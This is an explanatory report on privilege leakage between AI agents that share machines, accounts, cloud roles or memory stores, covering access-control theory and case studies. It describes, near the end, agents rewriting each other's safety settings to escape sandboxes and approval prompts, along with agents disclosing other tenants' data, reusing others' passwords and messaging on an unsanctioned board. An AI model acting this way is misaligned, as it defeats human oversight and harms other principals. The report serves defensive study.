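# Privilege leakage between AI agents that share a machine or account

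## Principals, authority and what it means for agents to share a machine

Privilege leakage occurs when one AI agent, without permission, reads another's files, changes what the other does, or acts in its name. It can happen when agents working for different people or organisations share a computer, cloud account or online service. Computers have served several users at once since the 1960s, and most of the terms for describing who may access what come from operating-system research in the 1960s and 1970s. AI agents add to the problem because they choose their own actions as they run and usually have far more access than their tasks require.

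### Agents, principals and operators

An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools are ordinary programs that write a file, search the web or send an email. The loop starts when the user sends a message. The runtime, which is the software around the model, combines the message with the agent's stored notes and a description of the available tools, then passes everything to the model. The model returns text that requests a tool call. The runtime makes the call, appends the result and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. Because the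 model acts on the computer only through the runtime, the agent has the same access as its runtime.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent's principal as the human or organisation on whose authority the agent acts and who ultimately answers for what it does. The operator is whoever runs the infrastructure on which the agent executes. A company that runs its own agents on its own servers is both principal and operator. If a designer rents an assistant from a hosting firm, the designer is the principal and the firm is the operator, which may be running assistants for hundreds of other customers on the same hardware.

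An agent can get authority in two ways, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). Either the user delegates access so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or the agent has its own managed identity, which holds the access.

Older security literature uses "principal" a little differently. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity inside the computer that receives authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. In practice, this is often an account. Much of the trouble with agents comes from the difference between these two senses, because a single account may represent a person, all the programs that person has started, and somebody else's agent.

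### Accounts, permissions and ambient authority

An operating system uses accounts to track whose programs and files are whose. Every running program runs under an account, and every file has an owner and a set of permissions. On Linux and similar systems, the owner sets read, write and execute permissions separately for their own account, a named group and everyone else. A three-digit number represents these settings. Mode 755 on a folder gives the owner full control and lets everyone else list and enter it, while mode 750 shuts out everyone except the owner and the group.

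When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) compares the program's account with the file's permissions. It does not check which program made the request or on whose behalf. A program that Alice starts can therefore open nearly anything she can. Access-control researchers call this ambient authority. The permission comes with the account, and the program uses it just by naming a file. The main alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as an unforgeable ticket. A program can then open only the things someone has given it a ticket for. Research systems have used capabilities for half a century, but ordinary Windows and Linux machines mostly rely on ambient authority.

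A text editor running with its user's full privileges does little harm because a person directs each step, but an agent directs its own steps. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers. They describe it and similar agents as running with the full privileges of the user who launches them, including access to the command line, files, browser and any stored passwords. Each stage of the runtime holds those same privileges, so no internal boundary would contain a fault in one stage. The faults are familiar ones, such as a missing check on a file path, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the authority behind them sets them apart.

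Separate accounts would help, and every major operating system offers them. But the programmer Alpert (2025) points out in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that people do all their work under a single account. There is also no good way to let an agent use everything on a computer except the password manager, the bank account and a few files containing keys.

The classic remedy is least privilege, the rule that each program and user should hold only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. Fifty years later, practice still falls well short. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to organisations assigning permissions by job role, because nobody could reissue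 a human employee's access for each new task. An agent's tasks arrive as machine-readable text, so the paper argues that software could compute a fresh set of permissions for each one. Asking the user to approve permissions instead has limits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor whose customers approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, and a person who approves requests that often is probably not reading them closely.

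### Grades of sharing

In this report, agents cohabit when they share a machine, an operating-system account, a cloud account or a service that keeps data. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is to minimize what several users depend on together, because any shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them. How much two agents share varies widely.

When two agents run under one account, the kernel cannot tell them apart. Some designs separate them even less. AIOS, a runtime for hosting agents, runs them inside a single server process, and *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that one agent can then reach the runtime's internals directly. OpenClaw routes messages to its agents through a program called the gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) can by default list,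 read and search the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, including the transcripts of other users.

Separate accounts let the kernel tell agents on one machine apart, but file permissions determine whether it keeps them out of each other's files. For years Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, gave new home folders mode 755, which let every account look into every other's folder unless an individual file had stricter settings. Supporters of this default were thinking of people who shared a desktop and wanted to swap files easily. The forum post *Private home directories for Ubuntu 21.04 onwards?* proposed a change after "more than 14 years of debate". It pointed to cloud servers, which typically have one administrator account and several less privileged worker accounts. OMG! Ubuntu (2021), a news site, reported that Ubuntu's security lead called the old default "more like a footgun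 than a feature", since an attacker who took over one worker account could more easily get at the others' data. New home folders have had mode 750 since version 21.04. The worker accounts in this example weren't for AI agents, but a server with one account per agent has the same layout.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a separate standard account for agents, which lets Windows control an agent's access independently of its user's. The agent works in its own Windows session, which Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* calls more efficient than a full virtual machine.

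Containers separate agents more than accounts do. Each container has its own view of files and processes, but all containers on a host use the same kernel. Virtual machines each have their own kernel and share only the hardware and the software that divides it up.

The remaining two kinds of sharing don't depend on sharing a machine. Agents on different computers may hold credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission) for the same cloud account, which give them access to the same rented storage and databases. They may also use the same package repository, a service from which programs download software components, or the same memory store, a database of notes that agents keep from session to session. Both kinds of sharing can occur however well the agents' machines are separated, so they shouldn't be ranked as safer than separate virtual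 machines. For example, two agents in separate virtual machines may share no files but still write to the same memory store.

### Leakage as the difference between two sets

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes access control as a matrix, which makes it possible to say exactly which privileges leak. The rows are domains, meaning contexts in which a program runs with certain powers, and the columns are objects such as files and processes. Each cell lists what the domain may do to the object. In Lampson's example, domain 1 owns a file, can read and write it, and has given domains 2 and 3 permission to read it.

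For cohabiting agents one can fill in this matrix twice. The first version records what the principals have granted, with one row per agent. The second records what the machines and services actually allow. Take a single agent, and let *G* be the set of resource-action pairs in its row of the first version, such as "Alice's code folder, write". Let *E* be the set of pairs that it can in fact exercise. The agent's leakage *L* is then

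*L* = *E* − *G*,

that is, every pair that is in *E* but not in *G*. This only restates Lampson's matrix in the language of sets.

The restatement does show why sharing an account is such a poor arrangement. Lampson counts something as a domain only if its access can differ from that of other domains. Two agents under one account fail this test because they occupy a single row, and *E* is the same set for both. If each agent can do at least what its own principal granted, *E* contains everything granted to either agent. Each agent's leakage therefore includes everything the other principal granted only to the other agent. Changing the permissions on individual files can't prevent this, because file permissions distinguish only between accounts.

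Filling in *G* is harder than it looks because few people write down what an agent must not access. Bob, for example, has probably never told Alice's agent not to read his notes. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, also from Saltzer and Schroeder, an agent should have access only where someone has given permission, so Bob's notes are outside *G* unless he says otherwise.

Documentation is a poor guide to *E*. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends picking one deployed agent and inspecting the authority of its running process rather than the architecture diagram. The inspection should list every destructive action the agent could take without a fresh human decision, including actions through other services and through any path that issues new credentials.

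Agents do not reliably keep the two sets apart. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) reports experiments in which agents had tools that could reach the data of another tenant (another customer of the same system). Several agents raised the question of authorisation but supplied the data anyway. One noted that a successful tool call was not evidence of permission and asked the user to confirm clearance, but still included the other tenant's figures in its answer.

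### An example with two agents

Suppose Alice and Bob each have an agent on the same build server, a computer that turns source code into finished software. Each principal owns a code folder, a token for deploying the finished software, and a file or database of agent memory. Each agent has permission to read and write its own principal's three resources, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of resource and action. The server holds six resources in all, which makes 12 pairs.

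| Arrangement | Granted to each agent | Exercisable by each | Leakage | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 6 | 12 | 6 | Reading and writing all three of the other's resources |
| Separate accounts, folders readable but not writable by others | 6 | 9 | 3 | Reading all three |
| Separate containers, one shared memory store | 6 | 8 | 2 | Reading and writing the other's memory |

In the third row, we assume that the store checks only whether a request comes from one of its clients, and lets both agents read and write every note. The containers keep the code folders and tokens separate, but they don't restrict access to the database, which both agents reach over the network.

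These counts rank the arrangements by how many pairs leak, which is not quite the same as how dangerous they are. With separate accounts, all three leaked pairs are reads, but one is a read of Bob's deployment token, and an agent that can read the token can usually use it to deploy. If the table also had a column for each principal's live website, with "deploy" as the action, each agent would start with 7 granted pairs, and leakage would be 7 under one account and 4 under separate accounts.

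Saltzer and Schroeder write that to find out whether a certain O'Hara could get at a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara could change the rule on who has access, whether O'Hara could change who may change that rule, and so on. For an agent, the checks must also cover other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that an agent's reach may depend on the actions of other agents it can influence, and that a review of individual permissions will miss this. In the container arrangement, Alice's agent cannot deploy Bob's software, but it can leave a note in the memory of Bob's agent, which can. Whether the website belongs in *E* then depends on how Bob's agent treats its notes, which no permission table records, so the count of direct pairs is best read as a minimum.

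### Three neighbouring problems

Authorised delegation can look like leakage from outside, because in both cases an agent handles things that belong to somebody else, but in delegation the owner has granted the access. If Bob asks Alice's agent to fix a fault in his code and gives it write access to his folder, *G* grows from 6 pairs to 7. Under the single account *E* stays at 12, so leakage drops from 6 to 5, although nothing on the server has changed. Lampson's matrix controls such grants with a "copy flag", a mark on a permission that lets its holder pass it on. Withholding the flag prevents an untested subordinate program from giving the access away. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a comparable limit for agents, under which an agent that delegates part of a task should pass on only the strict subset of its permissions that the part requires.

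Prompt injection is hostile text that an agent obeys. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that it works because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel, and that hostile text further blurs the boundary between the two. An agent that reads a malicious web page and then deletes its own principal's files has suffered an injection, but every action lay within *G*. Leakage needs no hostile text. *The Stochastic Deputy* found that earlier GPT and Gemini configurations complied with a fake official directive in all 18 trials, while three versions of GPT-5.6 complied in none of 15. Swapping the model changed how often agents obeyed, but it would not have added any pair to *E* or removed one. When both problems occur, the agent attempts what the injection tells it to, and leakage determines how far it gets.

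Sandbox escape also enlarges *E*, but only by breaking a boundary that someone set, when a check that should have refused access fails. Leakage can occur even when every check works as its designer intended. OpenClaw's documentation lists default access to other agents' sessions among the findings that the project closes without action, because it promises only one trust boundary per gateway and that access stays inside it. This position is reasonable for a household or a close-knit team. But an operator who puts two strangers' assistants on one gateway creates leakage without any defect in the software. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* therefore prescribes a complete separate instance for each such customer, with its own container, credentials and workspace.

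### Reading, influencing and impersonating

Leakage between agents takes three forms. One agent can read another's files, messages or memory. It can influence the other agent by changing something that agent will later rely on, such as code, settings or notes. It can also impersonate the other agent by acting with its credentials or under its name. Impersonation can happen without a stolen key, through a confused deputy, which is a program that holds authority from one party and mistakenly uses it for another.

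Reading and influencing correspond to the first two violations in Saltzer and Schroeder's list, unauthorised release and unauthorised modification of information. Influence can also cause the third, denial of use, as when one agent deletes or locks another's files. Impersonation has no separate entry in the list, but it deserves one for agents because whoever reads a token in a readable folder on one machine can use it to act on others. In the example, the common account exposes Alice and Bob to reading, influence and impersonation, the readable folders to reading and impersonation, and the shared memory store to reading and influence.

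### One operator's agents and different principals' agents

Much of the best evidence on these three forms concerns agents that a single operator ran for its own purposes and meant to keep separate. The evaluation group METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents, all working for OpenAI, exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board in July 2026. Reid and colleagues would class this as "singular governance", in which one organisation controls every agent and can change any rule. They contrast it with federated governance, in which several organisations deploy agents under an agreed framework, and with open environments that have no central authority.

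The mechanism is the same whether or not the agents share a principal. A kernel checks accounts and a storage service checks keys, and neither checks which principal an agent acts for. If a path is open between two agents of one company, it is also open between Alice's and Bob's agents on the same set-up. *E* is therefore identical in both cases, and an experiment on a company's own agents is good evidence about it.

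The rates at which agents use the path in single-operator cases should not be taken as estimates for other cases, because they could be too high or too low. One company's agents often share a task, and Reid and colleagues observe that agents tend to assume that requests from other agents have approval. That could make cooperation through an unintended channel more common among them than among agents of unrelated principals. But agents of rival principals may have reasons to read or tamper with each other's data that agents of the same company lack.

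A single operator that finds a leak can redraw the boundary, and the data has at least stayed in-house. But once data crosses between organisations, the one that lost it cannot take it back on its own. Bob cannot change permissions on Alice's side, and he may not have access to the logs that would show what her agent did.

Agents acting for different principals already meet on a small scale. Reid and colleagues, who consulted industry in mid-2026, report that organisations rarely connect agents by design, but that agents acting for different principals within an organisation may encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. They also warn that a company can misjudge which setting it is in. For example, a service built for human customers has to deal with an outside agent as soon as one customer sends an AI assistant instead of logging in.

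## Reading what belongs to another agent

An agent reads what belongs to another agent when it obtains information that the other agent's principal never gave it permission to have. This is a loss of confidentiality. The other agent's principal may never find out, because the information does not change and the other agent carries on as before.

The loss happens in stages. At first the data is only reachable, meaning that Alice's agent could open Bob's notes if it tried. The set *E* in the previous section records exactly this. Next, the data enters the agent's context, which is the text that the runtime passes to the model on a given turn. Finally, the agent may disclose it, for example by repeating it to Alice, sending it to an outside service or saving it where others can read it. Each stage depends on the one before:

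P(disclosed) = P(reachable) × P(in context, if reachable) × P(disclosed, if in context).

Permissions determine the first factor. The second depends on what the agent looks for and what its runtime fetches automatically. The third depends mostly on the model. Most studies measure only one of the three, so their percentages are not comparable.

Tests that look only at an agent's final answer can miss a lot of leakage. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) points out that sensitive data also travels through messages between agents, shared memory and the inputs agents give their tools. Data that stops at the second stage has already partly left its owner's control, because the agent's context goes to whoever runs the model and often into a saved transcript.

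All of this can happen without an attacker. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested three agents on tasks involving simulated users (Singapore AISI, 2026). No agent was both fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents that completed a task often opened information they did not need or sent it to the wrong recipient.

### Local files and program output

Two agents running under one account can read each other's files even when all the software works as intended. On Linux, they can normally read each other's environment variables too. These are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep keys in them.

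Some runtimes add their own restrictions, such as limiting an agent's file tool to one folder. These work only if the runtime's code is correct. To study how that code fails, Zhang and colleagues collected the 602 security advisories (public notices of a flaw) that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the fix and 26 because there was no code to scan, which left 446. Of these, 12 were critical and 134 high in severity. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, where a caller gets around a check on what it may do. Another 31 concerned path traversal, where a file path leads the program outside the folder it should stay in.

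A web browser limits the damage from such faults by displaying pages in a separate process with few privileges. OpenClaw has no equivalent, because every part of its runtime holds the user's full privileges. Zhang and colleagues note that a sandbox around the command line does not help if the runtime works out file paths outside the sandbox.

Standard code scanners missed most of these flaws. On 217 held-out advisories, two widely used scanners found 21.7% and 13.8%. Rules written for agent runtimes raised this to 66.8% and 75.1%, although the scoring was generous because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the fix had changed. On OpenClaw's current code, only 6 of 50 sampled warnings were real.

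All 446 advisories come from one project, and the large number may partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws. The study also doesn't count how many of the flaws would have let one agent read another's data. Still, it gives operators good reason not to rely on checks inside a runtime to keep two principals' agents apart.

Separate accounts should protect files better, but they are easy to set up wrongly. McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer* describes how its writer installed OpenClaw on a dedicated Mac Mini, under its own account and without administrator rights. OpenClaw's built-in security audit found only that the firewall was off. The writer then switched to the agent's account and found that it could read the documents, downloads and cloud-synchronised files in the personal home folder. Recent versions of macOS usually close the standard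 folders to other accounts, and the writer never worked out why these were open. Closing the whole home folder to everyone but its owner solved the problem.

This is one person's experience on one machine. It stopped at the first stage, since nothing suggests the agent ever opened the files. The effect was much like that of the old Ubuntu default. OpenClaw's audit missed the problem because it checks OpenClaw's own settings, not the operating system's.

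Secrets can also enter an agent's context without the agent looking for them. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions for the model with small programs for it to run. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed these to 3,156, which they ran in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. Of those, 437 leaked them through carelessness and 83 were malicious.

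The most common mistake was forgetting to remove test code that prints values such as access tokens to the screen. On an ordinary computer only the user sees this output, but an agent's runtime adds it to the model's context, where anyone who can question the agent may be able to get it. This exposure made up 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills. Another 77 skills passed credentials in ways such as command-line arguments, which other programs on the machine can often see. One skill wrote a private signing key to the computer's temporary folder, which all accounts share. Unless the file had stricter permissions, any account could have copied the key before the skill cleaned up.

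Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills leak "during normal execution". But 237 of the carelessly written skills leaked only when the researchers planted a hostile instruction in something the skill read. "Normal execution" must therefore include reading hostile text, and the share of skills that leak without it is much lower.

Most of these credentials belong to the agent's own user, so a printed token becomes leakage between agents only when other agents can read the transcript. On a shared OpenClaw gateway, they can by default. If Bob's agent runs a skill that carelessly prints his token, Alice's agent can find the token by searching the transcript. Deleting the original may not help. After developers removed hard-coded credentials from 107 code repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

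### One cloud account

Cloud providers control access through roles, which are named sets of permissions that a program takes on when it runs. If a role covers every resource of some type in the customer's account, the program has those permissions on all of them wherever it runs.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found such roles in a toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. When a developer launches an agent with a single command, the toolkit sets up the runtime, a memory store, a repository for the agent's container image (the packaged files from which a container starts) and a role. By default, the role's permissions covered all resources of each type in the account, rather than only the new agent's.

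Every agent with a default role could therefore read and alter the memories of every other agent in the account. It could download any container image, including images for programs unrelated to agents, and images often contain source code and settings. It could also start any other agent and use any code interpreter, a component that runs code an agent has written. Each interpreter has its own role, so an agent that used another agent's interpreter acted with that interpreter's permissions.

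The excess access grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. If *n* agents with default roles each have one memory store, each role covers all *n* stores, although the agent needs only its own. That makes *n*(*n* − 1) unintended agent-store pairs, or 90 for ten agents. Naming only the agent's own store in each role would reduce this to zero.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December and gave clarifications on 28 January 2026. It did not dispute the finding, but said that the toolkit's roles have "a flat permission structure" that departs from least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". The documentation now warns that the default roles are for development and testing. Unit 42 describes no change to the roles themselves.

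Palo Alto Networks sells products that detect excessive permissions, so it has an interest in such findings, but AWS's reply confirms the facts. Unit 42 describes the danger as an attacker taking over one agent and then reaching the others, but an agent that nobody has attacked has the same broad permissions.

AWS's answer is fair for a developer who tries out one agent in an empty account. It is weaker for a company where several teams test agents in the same account, since test agents may hold real customer data and keys. A warning also helps only if someone goes back and replaces a role that already works. Unit 42 doesn't report how many customers kept the defaults, so the case shows what the permissions allowed but not how often anyone used them to read data.

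### Pooled memory

A service whose agents keep notes on many users can give each user a separate store or keep all the notes together and label them by user. *RedMem-Store* (2026), which describes the memory system of the social network RedNote, explains why large services keep users' notes together. Each separate store needs its own indexes, logs and settings, and RedNote has to manage memories for 400 million users. In a pooled store, users share these resources, and only a filter on the user's ID keeps one person's memories out of another's results.

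The filter matters because of how agents search their notes. The usual method turns each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software does the same to the query and ranks the notes by cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|),

where *q* is the embedding of the query and *m* that of a note. Nothing in this formula depends on who wrote the note. If Alice's agent searches for how to deploy the website, Bob's note on deploying his website is an excellent match. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) makes the same criticism of systems that retrieve by relevance alone. The ranking can stay if something else limits what it applies to. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) uses cosine similarity too, but only within the notes visible to a particular pair of user and agent.

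*MemLeak* (Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such a limit. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, summarise the work. The experiments used synthetic users whose memories sat in one pool, and searches for one user returned entries belonging to another. Three different measures could each block the path:

- Partitioning the store, so that a search covers only one user's entries.
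- Filtering by ownership, so that a search of the common store considers only entries labelled with the right user.
- Checking ownership afterwards, so that the software removes other users' entries from the results before the model receives them.

Partitioning, filtering and checking afterwards are all done by ordinary software outside the model, and none depends on the model's discretion. Partitioning is the most expensive at RedNote's scale. A filter protects only the searches that programmers remembered to apply it to. Checking afterwards can leave the agent with too few of the user's own notes. If a search returns the ten best matches from everyone and nine belong to other people, the agent is left with one.

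Lin and colleagues turn the common idea into a requirement that they call principal-scoped retrieval. For every query *q* from a principal *π* to a memory *M*, the retrieved set *R* must satisfy

*R*(*q*, *π*, *M*) ⊆ {*m* ∈ *M* : *π* ∈ scope(*m*)},

where scope(*m*) is the set of principals with current permission to see entry *m*. In other words, a search may return fewer of the permitted entries than exist, but never an entry outside them.

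The hard part is deciding the scope of each note, because a label with one user's name is often too crude. Suppose Bob tells an assistant one thing privately and another in a group chat with Alice. The assistant's notes on both carry his name, but only the second is suitable for the group. *Authorization Before Context* therefore checks whether everyone present belongs to a note's intended audience.

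Notes that an agent writes for itself are harder still to protect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. The agent learns one member's preferred methods for crystallography, the study of crystal structures, and saves them in a shared "playbook" to improve its work. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the first researcher's unpublished direction. A filter would let the playbook through because it belongs to the whole group. Lin and colleagues would require a separate check on such summaries, covering every entry that went into them.

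Measurements suggest that pooled systems often leak at the second stage or leave data open at the first. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sent 192 test requests to a memory service, 164 of them for notes outside the requester's scope. Searches by meaning returned forbidden notes in 43.9% of those 164 cases. They also missed 14.3% of the notes that the requester was entitled to see. The service was far better at keeping fleets of agents apart than at separating individual scopes. In a separate experiment, none of 80 attempts crossed from one fleet to another.

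*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, shows why tests should check shared memory as well as the agents' own contexts. The rate of visibility violations, in which information becomes visible to the wrong party, was 11.0% for agents without memory, 10.1% for agents with only private memories and 36.5% for agents with both private and shared memory. Instructions to respect privacy did not eliminate the problem. Yet within the agents' own contexts, violations fell from 11.0% without memory to 1.0% with both kinds. A test that looked only at contexts would have counted this as a gain for privacy, even though much of the shared store was open to people who should not have seen it. Agents with both kinds of memory also sent each other about half as many messages as agents without memory and did their tasks more completely.

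Once another user's data enters its context, an agent can use it as well as repeat it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) found that agents sometimes log in with another user's password retrieved from shared memory.

### Leaving the decision to the model

Some systems give one agent everyone's data and rely on the model to decide who may receive what. This design completes the first two stages, so a leak can be prevented only at the third.

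In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in this position. In one scenario, the model guards a salary database. A human resources director is allowed to ask about it and an engineer is not, but the engineer may claim false authority or use role-play to get an answer. The privacy score measures how well the model avoids unauthorised disclosure. The utility score measures how well it serves people who have permission, since a model that refused everyone would get a perfect privacy score.

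| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret, but it also failed to answer many people who had a right to the information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. GLM-5.3 did well on both, so a model can protect secrets and still answer the people it should. Even so, its privacy score was below 100.

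Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of its failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much older model, fell from 97 to 82 within five rounds and stayed there.

Yang and colleagues trace the weakness partly to training. Chat models learn from conversations with one user, and the interfaces in the study had only one user role, so the software had to put everyone's messages in that role and label each with a name. A label such as "HR director" is therefore part of the text the model receives, whereas an operating system stores the requester's identity separately from the request. Changing the style of the labels had little effect on access control.

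These tests used invented people, companies and secrets, and another language model played the users, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a real assistant would leak. The tests also covered one agent with several principals, not two agents that share a machine. The results are still relevant to agents that share a machine, because an agent that has already read another's notes is in the same position as the agent guarding the salary database. Retrieval that enforces permissions avoids the problem because the model never receives the information it could leak.

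### Side channels

In all the routes so far, an agent opens an object such as a file, a note or a container image. A side channel reveals data without the agent opening anything. It is a measurable by-product of computation, such as a service's response time, that depends on someone else's data.

Prompt caching is the best-documented example for language models. A model has to process the whole prompt before it starts to answer. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions, so providers save the results of that work and reuse them when a new prompt begins the same way, which makes the answer start sooner. If customers share a cache, a quick response suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

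Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, measured how common this was. For each provider, they collected response times under two conditions, one in which a cache would help and one in which it could not. They then tested statistically whether both sets of times could have come from the same distribution. By varying which accounts sent the prompts, they could also tell whether a cache served one user, one organisation or everyone. They detected caching at eight of 17 providers. Seven of those eight, including OpenAI, shared a cache between all customers.

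The team told the providers before publishing. At least five made changes, including documenting how their caching worked and no longer sharing caches between organisations.

Such a signal carries little information. Response times can help confirm a guess about how somebody's prompt began, but they don't reveal the text to someone who has no idea what it says. The leak matters most when the possible prompts are few and predictable, and it is far less serious than a folder that other agents can read.

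This leak differs from the others in that nobody can find it by reviewing permissions. Lampson's matrix has no column for response times, so the leak appears in neither *G* nor *E* as the previous section defined them. The providers' remedy is to give each organisation its own cache, but all the agents in an organisation still share that cache, including those that work for different people.

### Are unguessable identifiers enough?

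Developers sometimes defend a pooled store by pointing out that every record has a long random identifier, so an agent that doesn't know the identifier of Bob's note can't request it. Guessing one is impractical. A common type of random identifier has 122 random bits, which allows about 5 × 10³⁶ values. In a store with a million records, an agent making a billion guesses a second would need more than 100 trillion years on average to find one.

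The defence also has a respectable basis in theory, because an unguessable identifier that opens one record is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's capability, an unforgeable ticket. But such an identifier protects the record only while no unauthorised party holds it and there is no other way to reach the record. Memory systems often meet neither condition.

Programmers treat identifiers as addresses, not secrets, so identifiers end up in settings files, logs and error messages. In the AgentCore case, an agent needed the identifier of another agent's memory to read it, a requirement Unit 42 calls the main barrier. But an agent's container image could contain that identifier, and the default role also gave access to all the images. The same permissions fault could therefore expose both the memory and the identifier needed to read it.

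An agent can find another agent's notes through search without knowing their identifiers. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, searches returned forbidden notes because they were relevant. When the researchers did supply identifiers, along with a key that covered the whole customer account, the service returned all 164 forbidden notes without further checking whose they were.

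The flaw is common enough to have its own entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and 10 of the 446 OpenClaw advisories belong to that class. The usual fix is to check ownership on every request, however long the identifier is. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for agents' memory operations and assumes that somebody may guess or collect another agent's memory identifiers. Its review interface changes a memory only if both the memory's identifier and the agent's match the record. It returns the same error for every mismatch, so the error doesn't reveal which identifier was wrong.

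This check protects one agent's memories from a person whose session belongs to another agent. It does not separate the people who run those agents, because everyone who uses the interface presents the same access token. Somebody who got past the check could approve, reject, merge or delete another agent's memories, as well as read them.

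## Changing another agent's behaviour through shared state

An agent influences another when it writes something that the other later treats as an instruction, a fact or a setting. Unauthorised influence is a loss of integrity, because the second agent's principal can no longer count on it to act only on sources the principal has accepted. For example, if Alice's agent edits Bob's notes, Bob's agent may act differently days later.

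One way to detect influence is to run the second agent on the same task with and without the first agent's entry in the store they share. Let *S* be the store without the entry, *S*⁺ the store with it, and *f*(*x*, *S*) what the agent does when it receives task *x* and can consult *S*. The entry has influenced the agent on that task if

*f*(*x*, *S*⁺) ≠ *f*(*x*, *S*).

Models often answer the same prompt differently, so experimenters have to repeat the runs. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to measure how one user's conversations affect another user's results. A difference shows that the entry had an effect, but not whether the effect was harmful or whether anyone had permission to cause it.

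Ordinary programs also change their behaviour when their settings are edited, but most files they open can't redirect them. A language-model agent might carry out a request typed into a spreadsheet cell, which a spreadsheet program would not do. This happens for the same reason that prompt injection works, and it means that meeting notes, comments in code and old chat messages can all steer the agent. The runtime labels text by source to help the model tell the sources apart, but these labels often disappear when software summarises, copies or forwards the text.

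Larger models don't seem to be immune. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested 20 models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. State left over from earlier sessions contaminated all of them, at rates from 20% to 100%. How long the contamination lasted depended on its content rather than on the model's size. The models corrected false facts that contradicted their training, but preferences behaved differently. This is plausible because a model may be able to check a claim about the capital of France against its training, but not a note about how Bob likes his reports.

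### Settings that other agents can edit

Editing an agent's settings is the most direct way to change its behaviour, because the runtime loads them without relying on a model to follow them. Coding agents often keep settings in the project folder, and some of these determine which actions need the user's approval and whether the agent runs in a sandbox. Any program running under the same account as the agent can usually edit them.

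The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hostile text could get GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, to switch off its own approval requests. Developers then began to stop agents from editing their own settings. In September 2025, Rehberger found that this left a gap when several agents run on one system. Willison (2025) explains in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that one agent could loosen another's restrictions, and the freed agent could then loosen the first agent's. Rehberger considered this practical with the tools and default settings of the time.

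*Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar result, which Kaplan reached at the company Origin before learning of Rehberger's work. The tests mainly used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent generally refused to weaken its own safety settings or was blocked by its sandbox, but each would rewrite the other's settings. Codex treated Claude Code's settings like any other project file, which a coding agent is expected to edit.

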